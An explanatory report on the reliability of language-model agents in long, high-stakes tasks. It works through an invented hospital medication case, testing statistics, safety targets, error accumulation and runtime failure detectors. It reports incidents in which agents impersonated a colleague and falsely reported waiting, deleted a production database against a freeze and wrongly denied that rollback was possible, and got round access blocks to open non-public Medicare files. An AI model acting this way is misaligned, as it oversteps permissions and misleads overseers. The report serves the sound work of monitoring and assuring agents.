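# Reliability of Language Models in High-Stakes, Multi-Step Work and the Role of Runtime Failure Detection

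## Agents, failures and runtime detectors: the basic concepts

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it produces only text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to software that carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as looking up a record, running a command or sending a message. The software then feeds the result back to the model so that it can continue. Companies and public bodies now give agents long tasks in medicine, finance, public administration and software operations.

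In a long task, a wrong entry near the start can pass through dozens of later operations, each correct in itself, and result in a wrong dose or an empty database. Developers test agents before deployment, but tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Many developers therefore also use *runtime failure detection*, in which a separate component monitors the agent's work and raises an alarm when the task looks likely to go wrong, preferably while someone can still intervene. Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, a branch of engineering that studied failure in computer systems long before language models existed. Its terms have narrower meanings than the same words in everyday use.

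### The medication case

When a patient leaves hospital, someone has to compare the drugs the patient took at home with those the ward started, changed or stopped, and write one correct list for the patient, the pharmacy and the family doctor. Clinicians call this medication reconciliation. In the invented example used here, a hospital gives this job to an agent. All figures about the hospital and the agent are also invented.

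A case opens when the ward marks a patient as ready to go home. The *harness*, the software around the model, builds the first input with the instructions, the patient's number and a description of the tools the model may call. The model outputs a request for the family doctor's medication list. The harness fetches the list, adds it to the input and calls the model again. A *step* is one such round of input, output and resulting action. Later steps fetch the ward chart and the round notes, compare the lists drug by drug, look for dangerous combinations, draft the discharge list and send it to the pharmacy. At step 30 the model outputs a closing message, and the harness stops. A *run* is the complete attempt, from first step to last, and a *trajectory* is the record of a run.

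The word "agent" covers the model and the harness together, as it does in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The definition matters when something fails, because a harness that cuts off the last page of a long ward note can ruin a case that the model would otherwise have handled correctly. Real runs vary in length, whereas the invented ones always take 30 steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long trajectory may be due to those failures rather than to the difficulty of the task.

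The hospital discharges 100,000 patients a year. Its agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and 5% of failed cases harm the patient. The hospital will accept at most 10 harmful failures per 100,000 cases.

### Faults, errors and failures

Suppose a patient is admitted with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the ward stops her apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The *fault* is the cause of the problem, here a defect in the software link to the ward chart that drops the field marking a drug as stopped. When the agent fetches the chart, its working list shows apixaban as a current drug, and this wrong state is the *error*. If the patient's discharge list then includes apixaban as a drug to keep taking, the system has breached the hospital's requirements, and this breach is the *failure*.

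An error can be corrected before it causes a failure. At step 19, the agent fetches the ward-round notes, which record that a doctor stopped apixaban because of the bleeding. It removes the drug from the list before anything leaves the hospital, so the run succeeds. But the fault remains and will produce the same error for the next patient whose ward stops a drug.

What counts as a failure depends on the requirement. Wang and colleagues write a requirement in four parts: the outcome to reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and the budget of time or computation. For the medication agent, the outcome is a complete and correct list at the pharmacy. A condition might be that no listed drug appears in the patient's allergy record, and the permitted actions would include reading the chart but not altering it. An agent can therefore reach the right outcome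 and still fail. Wang and colleagues contrast a malformed tool call, which a run may recover from, with an unauthorised disclosure, which is a safety failure whatever the final answer.

Many failures are *silent failures*, which produce no error message or other sign that something went wrong. For example, if the list with apixaban on it reaches the pharmacy, the pharmacy's computer accepts it and the harness records a completed case.

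Such a failure can look ordinary from within the run, as in a trajectory from a simulated software company that Wang and colleagues analyse. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the repository being copied. In the terms defined above, the fault was the choice to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory, and the error was the false assumption that Alex had received the question. The agent twice observed evidence against that assumption, but no part of the system reacted to it.

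### Capability, reliability and safety

An agent that has correctly reconciled a difficult case once has shown *capability*, meaning that it can do the task. *Reliability* is a stronger property, meaning that the agent does the task every time under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two scores that show the difference. The score pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, while pass^k counts it only if all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on nine attempts in ten, each independent of the others, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The pass@5 score overstates a patient's chance of getting a correct list, because the patient's list comes from a single run.

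The phrase "under stated conditions" matters because an agent may be reliable while the chart system responds promptly and much less reliable when requests time out. The hospital can learn little about the agent's reliability during timeouts from a figure measured when the system was responding well. An average success rate also does not show whether failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues observe that if an agent always fails on the same recognisable kind of task, people can keep those tasks for themselves, which they cannot do if it fails equally often but unpredictably.

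*Safety* concerns how bad the failures are. Picture one medication agent that fails in 20 cases per 1,000, always by leaving a line blank that the pharmacist notices and fills in. Another fails in only 5 cases per 1,000, always by putting back a drug that a doctor stopped because of bleeding. The agent with 5 failures is the more reliable of the two, and no hospital should prefer it. (Usage varies here. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one dimension of reliability, while Wang and colleagues put both under "dependability" and reserve "reliability" for completing the task. The narrower usage seems better for detectors, because a detector can improve safety without completing a single extra task.)

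An agent that stops at the first doubtful entry and passes the case to a pharmacist will send out few dangerous lists, but it will also leave many cases unfinished. Wang and colleagues call a permitted stop of this kind "safe termination" and distinguish it from completion. Whether stopping is safe depends on when it happens. If the agent has cancelled an old prescription but not yet issued the new one, stopping leaves the patient with neither.

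### Two incidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live production database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a declared freeze on changes and against explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that restoring the earlier version would not work, and he recovered the data by hand.

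The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction to the model, since nothing blocked the deletion command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, which does not depend on the model following instructions. Such events also leave little time for anyone to step in. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) describes a later case in which the founder of the software company PocketOS lost three months of customer data to an agent in nine seconds.

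The second incident went unnoticed for much longer. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) states that on 18 June the agent met repeated blocks, found a way round them, opened non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's medical records. By the definitions above, this was a safety failure even if the agent had returned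 the right figure.

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly news of the breach travelled. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, in a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first looked at the email the next afternoon. The email reported no evidence of access to credentials, but the later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, so the retrospective account was incomplete at first. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven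 cyber incident*. Australia's security agencies had also missed the breach, and investigators would ask why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

### The parts of a detector

A *detector* is a component that monitors a run in progress and flags or scores likely failure. A full description of a detector covers what it observes, what it decides and what response follows. Designs differ greatly in what they observe, from the agent's tool calls to numerical signals inside the model. In the medication case, suppose the detector reads the draft discharge list and the ward-round notes at step 26. It computes a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if the score is above 0.7. After a flag, the harness holds the list and alerts the duty pharmacist, who looks at the case before the patient leaves.

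All of these parts have to work. If a flag only added a line to a log file, the same observation and score would protect nobody. In an extreme case, OpenAI's August review correctly identified the Medicare breach, but far too late for any response to prevent it.

A *guard* sits outside the model and can block an action that breaks a stated rule, for example by refusing to send any list that contains a drug from the patient's allergy record. It needs no estimate of how likely failure is, so it can enforce its rule dependably. But it can't catch errors the rule doesn't cover, so a guard with only the allergy rule would miss the apixaban error.

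A detector can also fail from the same cause as the agent, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Suppose the detector checked the draft against the ward chart instead of the round notes, and fetched the chart through the same defective link. Both the agent and the detector would then treat apixaban as a current drug, so the detector would not flag the error.

### Measuring a detector

Take 1,000 cases from the invented hospital. With 30 steps at 99.5% each, and nothing to repair an error, about 140 of them fail and 860 are sound. To score the detector, evaluators can let it watch these runs while its alarms have no effect, and afterwards compare the alarms with the outcomes. Four combinations are possible:

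| | Run fails | Run is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises a flag | Caught failure: 84 | False alarm: 43 |
| Detector stays silent | Missed failure: 56 | Correct silence: 817 |

The detector catches 84 of 140 failures, or 60%. Its *coverage* is the share of harmful failures that it flags early enough to prevent the harm. Of the 140 failures, 7 are harmful. If the detector flags 5 of these, but one of them only after the patient has gone home and taken the drug, its coverage is 4 out of 7, or about 57%. The two percentages are close in this example, but they can differ widely. A detector that caught 84 harmless failures, such as misplaced commas, and none of the 7 harmful ones would still catch 60% of failures, but its coverage would be zero.

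The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that the detector flags, here 43 out of 860, or 5%. Some developers report it per step instead. If a detector has a 5% chance of flagging each sound step, independently of the others, a sound run of 30 steps has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

Changing the threshold from 0.7 changes both coverage and the false-alarm rate. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failed runs have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a failed and a successful run, the failed run scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about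 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would score 1.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Suppose a detector assigns 90% confidence to 100 runs, of which 70 succeed, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 60 succeed. Its confidence is 20 points too high for the first group and accurate for the second. Rabanser and colleagues group runs by confidence in this way, weight each group's gap by its share of all runs and add up the results. In this example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. It is usually called the expected calibration error, and zero is ideal.

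A detector can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If it assigned 86% confidence to each of the hospital's 1,000 cases, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 860 of them succeed, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it gives every case the same score. Halving every risk score in the five-run example would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Neither measure accounts for how harmful a failure is or how early the alarm comes, so coverage should be reported separately.

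Before the hospital switches the agent on, someone has to relate such figures to the limit of 10 harmful failures per 100,000 cases. This is usually done in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a *safety case*. That argument would be hard to make with the invented detector. Without the detector, the agent would cause about 700 harmful failures in 100,000 cases, and a coverage of 4 in 7 still leaves 300.

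## How reliable high-stakes work must be, and how far testing can show it

The rest of the invented hospital's safety argument depends on its chosen limit of 10 harmful failures per 100,000 cases. To set such a limit, engineers list the ways a system can hurt people, rate the severity of each, decide how often they would tolerate it, and divide that frequency by the amount of work the system will do. No practical amount of testing is enough to show that a system meets the strictest limits.

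### From a list of harms to a number

For the medication agent, the list of failures might include a stopped drug that reappears, as apixaban did in the earlier example, a heart drug missing from the medication list, a tenfold dose, and one drug entered twice under two names. Clinicians then rate each failure by the harm it could do, from a misspelt name that the pharmacist corrects, which hurts nobody, to a restarted blood thinner, which can kill. Suppose the hospital calls a failure harmful if the patient needs extra treatment or suffers something worse, and its board will tolerate ten of these a year. With an exposure of 100,000 discharges a year, the target is 10 ÷ 100,000, or one harmful failure in 10,000 discharges.

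To meet this target, the agent may fail in at most 0.2% of cases, since 5% of failed cases cause harm. It now fails in about 14%. If the board decided that at most one of the ten allowed harmful failures could be fatal, the target for fatal failures would be 1 in 100,000. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) also set a target for each component of a system. They search systematically for hazards, then derive the targets from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to combinations of causes. In the hospital, the model and the link to the ward chart would each get a share of the ten allowed harmful failures.

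The unit of the failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight controls are most likely to have safety-related failures at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. A rate per case suits the medication agent because each patient faces the risk once, however long the run takes.

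### Targets in aviation and in IEC 61508

The best-known target of this kind is for large passenger aircraft. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins.

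The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and that roughly 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini translate this rate into a probability of about 0.1 that one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

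The Federal Aviation Administration does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ by itself. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and the calculation is insufficient if experience indicates that the catastrophic condition can occur. The agency also states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate.

Much industrial equipment follows IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor. The standard has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with separate targets for functions that act rarely and for those that act often or continuously. The bands below come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reproduces part 7 of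 the international text.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure each time the function is needed | High demand or continuous: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

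The hospital can't describe its agent as "SIL 3" based on the medication target of 10⁻⁴ per case. That figure matches SIL 3 only in the low-demand column, which is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the agent works all the time. Ten harmful failures a year is about 10⁻³ per hour, more than a hundred times too frequent even for SIL 1.

### Must a system only match the people it replaces?

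Many people would instead ask only that the agent do no worse than the staff who do the job today. Dong and colleagues list this among the principles for judging tolerable risk, under the name "globally at least equivalent". The case for it is strongest where people make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons fail so often that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, and could also operate where a surgeon could not. Suppose the hospital's staff currently send out 50 harmful lists per 100,000 cases and an agent would send out 20. If the board insists on at most 10, it rejects the agent, and 30 more patients are harmed each year than if it had accepted.

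But Littlewood and Strigini also warn that even the requirement to make the risk no worse is often ambiguous. Their example is replacing an alarm system, whose effect on risk depends on its mix of false and missed alarms, its display and the training of its operators. Unless the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one, a single comparison of failure rates doesn't settle which is safer. Comparing the medication agent with pharmacists is difficult for the same reason. A pharmacist who misreads a chart usually harms one patient, whereas the defective chart link puts stopped drugs back on list after list until someone notices, so two services with the same yearly average can have very different worst weeks. The human rate is also hard to measure, since at 50 per 100,000 a hospital would expect to find only one harmful error in 2,000 old lists.

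An absolute limit avoids these problems, because the hospital can set it before anyone has built the agent and it doesn't loosen when current practice is poor. The two approaches overlap, though, since the British regulators set their limits by dividing up the accident rate of their own time. Where the present service is known to be bad, comparing the agent with people seems the better guide to whether to deploy it, provided that the hospital compares each severity of harm separately. The hospital still needs an absolute limit to decide when to switch the agent off.

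### What a run of successes proves

Suppose evaluators test the agent on *n* cases and see no harmful failure. If the true probability of a harmful failure is *p* per case, and the cases are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, evaluators need enough cases to make a clean record at that *p* no more than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

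The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 cases, or roughly 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the hospital needs about 46,000 cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text uses the same formula and also gets 30,000 test cases in its SIL 3 example. It requires three billion failure-free hours for the strict end of SIL 4 in continuous operation.

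The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the evidence. They find that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has worked for a time *t* without failure has an even chance of working for another *t*. After 30,000 clean cases, such an observer would therefore give even odds that the next 30,000 will also be clean.

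Bad agents fail this test quickly. The invented agent causes a harmful failure about once in 143 cases, so a few hundred cases would expose it. But a good agent can also fail. An agent with half the target failure rate, or 1 in 20,000, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a harmful failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/28 of the target. Evaluators can design the test to allow one failure, but they must then run about 47,000 cases and leave the fault in place, because repairing it creates a new system and the count starts again.

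The hospital could run a smaller test by checking for failures of any kind against the limit of 0.2%, which takes only 1,500 cases without a failure. However, the result then depends on the assumption that 5% of failures are harmful. A new model could pass the test even if that assumption were false, because it could have fewer failures but a larger share of them harmful.

### Why the conditions rarely hold for agents

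According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the calculation is valid only if test cases follow the same distribution as real use, the runs are independent with respect to the cause of failure, and there is an adequate way to detect any failure. Operators may pool experience from several sites only if the sites run the same software version, use it in similar ways and report failures effectively.

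Agents change often. The model's supplier may replace it, and the hospital's developers may edit the instructions or the harness. Testing the agent on 30,000 live discharges, with staff checking every list before release, would take about 110 days. If the model were replaced every three months, no version would finish the test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) says that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify why the earlier data still count.

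Replaying old records would be faster. If each run takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent can finish 30,000 runs in 50 hours. But someone still has to decide whether each list is right. At 20 minutes a list, a pharmacist would need 10,000 hours, or about six working years. When an agent's tasks last for hours or days, the runs also take a lot of time and computing, and errors have more steps in which to build up. Running 300 records a hundred times each would show a good deal about how the agent handles those 300 patients, but it would not provide 30,000 independent cases.

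An automatic judge would save the pharmacist time but would be less accurate. If it misses 30% of harmful failures, the hospital needs about 43,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. If it also wrongly fails one good list in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false failures in 30,000 cases, and a person must check each one. A judge that shares the agent's defective chart link would be worse, because no number of extra cases would reveal such a common-cause failure.

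The patients change as well. If the agent harms 1 in 100 dialysis patients, and they make up 2% of discharges, this group alone accounts for 20 harmful failures a year, twice the limit. A test set without dialysis patients would reveal none of these failures. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Dong and colleagues argue that an assessment should combine the pattern of real use with evidence of robustness to tiny changes in the input, because such changes can alter a machine-learning component's answer.

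Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that failure statistics suit most software at all. They dispute the assumption that the probability of success is the same each time a program runs. They describe a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536, which works 65,535 times and then fails. Another program handles every date correctly except 29 February, so it could run for almost four years without an error and fail the next day. In both cases, the test did not represent later use. An evaluator who knew about the counter or the date problem would have tested for it, but evaluators often don't know. An agent that keeps notes from one case to the next has the same weakness as the program with the counter, since its behaviour in case 40,000 may depend on something it stored in case 12.

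### The limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated how long a test of the aviation figures would take. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

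Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was the *reliability growth model*, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as developers repair bugs, and extrapolates. They applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the six recorded stages of repair. On the fitted curve, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures surface early, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

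Engineers also hoped that redundancy would make software reliable enough. If three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A short test can't establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

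Butler and Finelli saw a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring it by experiment, and neither option was appealing. They allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and the medication agent is arguably one. It handles about 11 cases an hour, and its target of 10⁻⁴ per case is far less strict than the aviation figure. The number of trials is therefore manageable, and the hospital's difficulties are the judge, the updates and the changing patients.

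Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as the development method's past record. If a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, and nothing else is known, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Mathematical proof can remove some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. The aviation software standard already reflected a similar conclusion. It set no numerical target for software errors and relied on disciplined development instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that systems were still required to have a very low probability of failure, but nothing adequately demonstrated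 that any of them did.

Other authors have often cited the 1993 article as setting a fixed limit on the reliability that can be shown, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they set one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and what engineers already know about systems of that kind. They argue that a claim must be considered together with the confidence in it. In the medication test, for example, 30,000 clean cases support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, below about 1 in 6,500 with 99%, and below about 1 in 43,000 with only 50%.

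They also note that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt from the number of tests to the test equipment and the judge. That doubt limits confidence. Suppose the hospital sees a 10% chance that its test cases don't represent real patients, and cautiously assumes that the claim is false if they don't. After 30,000 cases without a failure, its confidence is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, and even a billion more could not raise it above 90%. This limit seems more important for agents than the number of trials, because only better knowledge of the patients and the judge can raise it.

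### From testing to monitoring

If nobody can demonstrate that software is as reliable as a task requires, engineers can arrange the task so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this in 1993. They cited draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that never allowed an assessor to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. They also favoured safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the system they check.

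A runtime detector is a monitor of this kind. To cut the invented agent's roughly 700 harmful failures a year to 10, it would need 98.6% coverage. Demonstrating that coverage would take as many cases as demonstrating a harmful failure rate of 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*p* rule, a detector that may miss 1.4% of harmful failures has to catch about 210 in a row. The agent produces only seven harmful failures per 1,000 cases, so evaluators would have to run about 30,000 cases to collect 210.

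They can save most of that work by planting failures, for example by putting stopped drugs back on correct medication lists and checking whether the detector reacts. The result is valid only if planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out, in discussing redundant programs, that when one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. An agent's own failures may likewise cluster in the cases that are hardest for its detector, which would make them harder to spot than planted ones.

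## How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent can get almost every step right and still often fail a long task, because each step is another chance to go wrong. The simplest estimate of its chance of completing the task multiplies the chances of success at each step. Agents do better than this estimate when they correct their errors, and worse when one error leads to others.

### Independent steps

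Suppose a run has *N* steps, each step is right with probability *p* whatever happened before it, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of success is then pᴺ. At 99% per step, it falls below one half at 69 steps. The medication agent gets each of its 30 steps right 99.5% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.995³⁰ of cases, or 86%, which gives the earlier figure of 140 failures in 1,000 cases.

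| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99% |

Engineers can also calculate how reliable each step must be to meet a target. For 99.9% success over 100 steps, each step must succeed with probability 0.999^(1/100), or about 99.999%, which allows one error in 100,000 steps. When the permitted failure rate is small, dividing it by the number of steps gives nearly the same per-step error rate. The hospital can accept failures in 0.2% of its 30-step cases, so its agent can make only about one error in 15,000 steps, compared with one in 200 now.

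### Recovery from errors

The formula assumes that no error is ever repaired, but in the apixaban example the agent read the round notes at step 19 and took the drug off its list. Wang and colleagues describe such repairs with a model of three states. A run is sound, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step:

- a sound run becomes contaminated with probability *q*;
- a contaminated run becomes sound again with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated;
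- a failed run stays failed.

Wang and colleagues chose *q* = 3% and *b* = 5% for illustration, not from measurements. If the agent never recovers (*r* = 0), about 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, and more than half of those contain an error. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 64% of runs have not failed, and nearly all of those contain no error.

Recovery has such a large effect because it keeps most errors from becoming fatal. A contaminated run eventually either recovers or fails, and the chance that it fails is *b*/(*r* + *b*). Without recovery, this chance is 1, so every error is eventually fatal. With *r* at 25%, it is 0.05/0.30, or one in six. To get the same survival rate after 100 steps without recovery, developers would have to cut the error rate from 3% to less than 0.6%.

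Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is true for an agent that rarely recovers. But once the recovery rate *r* is well above the error rate *b*, the long-run failure rate per step is roughly *q* × *b*/(*r* + *b*), so halving the error rate helps about as much as doubling the recovery rate.

Recovery would also help the medication agent, but not enough to meet the hospital's 0.2% limit. If nothing irreversible happens before the list leaves the hospital, a run fails only if it ends with an error. A 10% chance per step of correcting an existing error would then reduce the agent's failure rate from 14% to 4.6%. Even if the agent always corrected an error at the next step, the rate would be 0.5%, because no later step could correct an error made at the last one. The hospital would therefore need a check between the agent's last step and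 the release of the list.

### Correlated errors

If errors bunch together in some runs while the average number of errors stays the same, more runs have no errors. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks fall faster than pᴺ, the rate expected if each of N steps succeeds independently with probability p. Their reason is that a confused agent tends to stay confused. Agents may well behave this way, and the paper correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of wrong steps, but it is a mistake to infer from this that fewer runs will be free of errors.

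Two steps are enough to show this. Let each be wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps are right in 98.01% of runs. If the two steps always go wrong together, both are right in 99% of runs. In general, with error rate ε per step:

P(both right) = (1 − ε)² + covariance of the two errors

Positive covariance between steps raises the chance of success. When the steps go wrong together, the formula in *Beyond pass@1* gives an upper limit of about 97% on that chance, which is below the true value.

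Over longer runs the difference can be large. Suppose the medication agent still gets 0.5% of its steps wrong, but in streaks that last five steps on average. A new streak then starts about once in 1,000 steps, and about 97% of runs contain no error, compared with 86% when errors are independent. (With more than two steps, positive correlation between pairs does not strictly guarantee this result. It does hold when the correlation comes from a shared cause that makes some runs worse throughout.)

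Success falls faster than exponentially only if the *hazard* rises. The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step among runs that have not yet failed. In the three-state model without recovery, it starts at zero because a run must pick up an error before it can fail. It reaches about 1% after ten steps, then climbs towards 3% as more of the surviving runs carry an error. Errors that make later failure more likely can therefore produce a faster-than-exponential decline, but correlation alone cannot.

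### What happens as tasks get longer

Khanal and colleagues also gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. With a basic harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. On even longer tasks it was slightly higher, at 52.1%.

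To show that the decline was faster than exponential, they compared two of the models with a baseline that treats a longer task as several short ones in a row. If a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours counts as four short tasks, Qwen3 30B should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. If a task of 5 to 30 minutes counts as two, Mistral Nemo should succeed on 28.6%, but it succeeded on only 12.1%. Across all ten models, however, six fall below the baseline on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, one of them barely, and only two do on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 84.8% of these longer tasks, against a predicted 74%. Overall, success dropped early and then levelled off, which a steadily rising hazard would not produce.

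The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. With partial credit for unfinished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25. This suggests that the number of steps an agent takes predicts accumulated error better than the time a person would need.

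The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues treat this as a sign of correlated errors, but the simpler explanation that the longer tasks were harder from the start seems more likely, since a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

### Errors that lead to more errors

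*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, gives better evidence that models are more likely to make an error after an earlier one. According to Wang and colleagues, Sinha's team gave models all the knowledge and plans that a task required, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The team then inserted wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier outputs, and accuracy on later steps fell. Because the experimenters chose where to put the errors, task difficulty cannot explain the drop.

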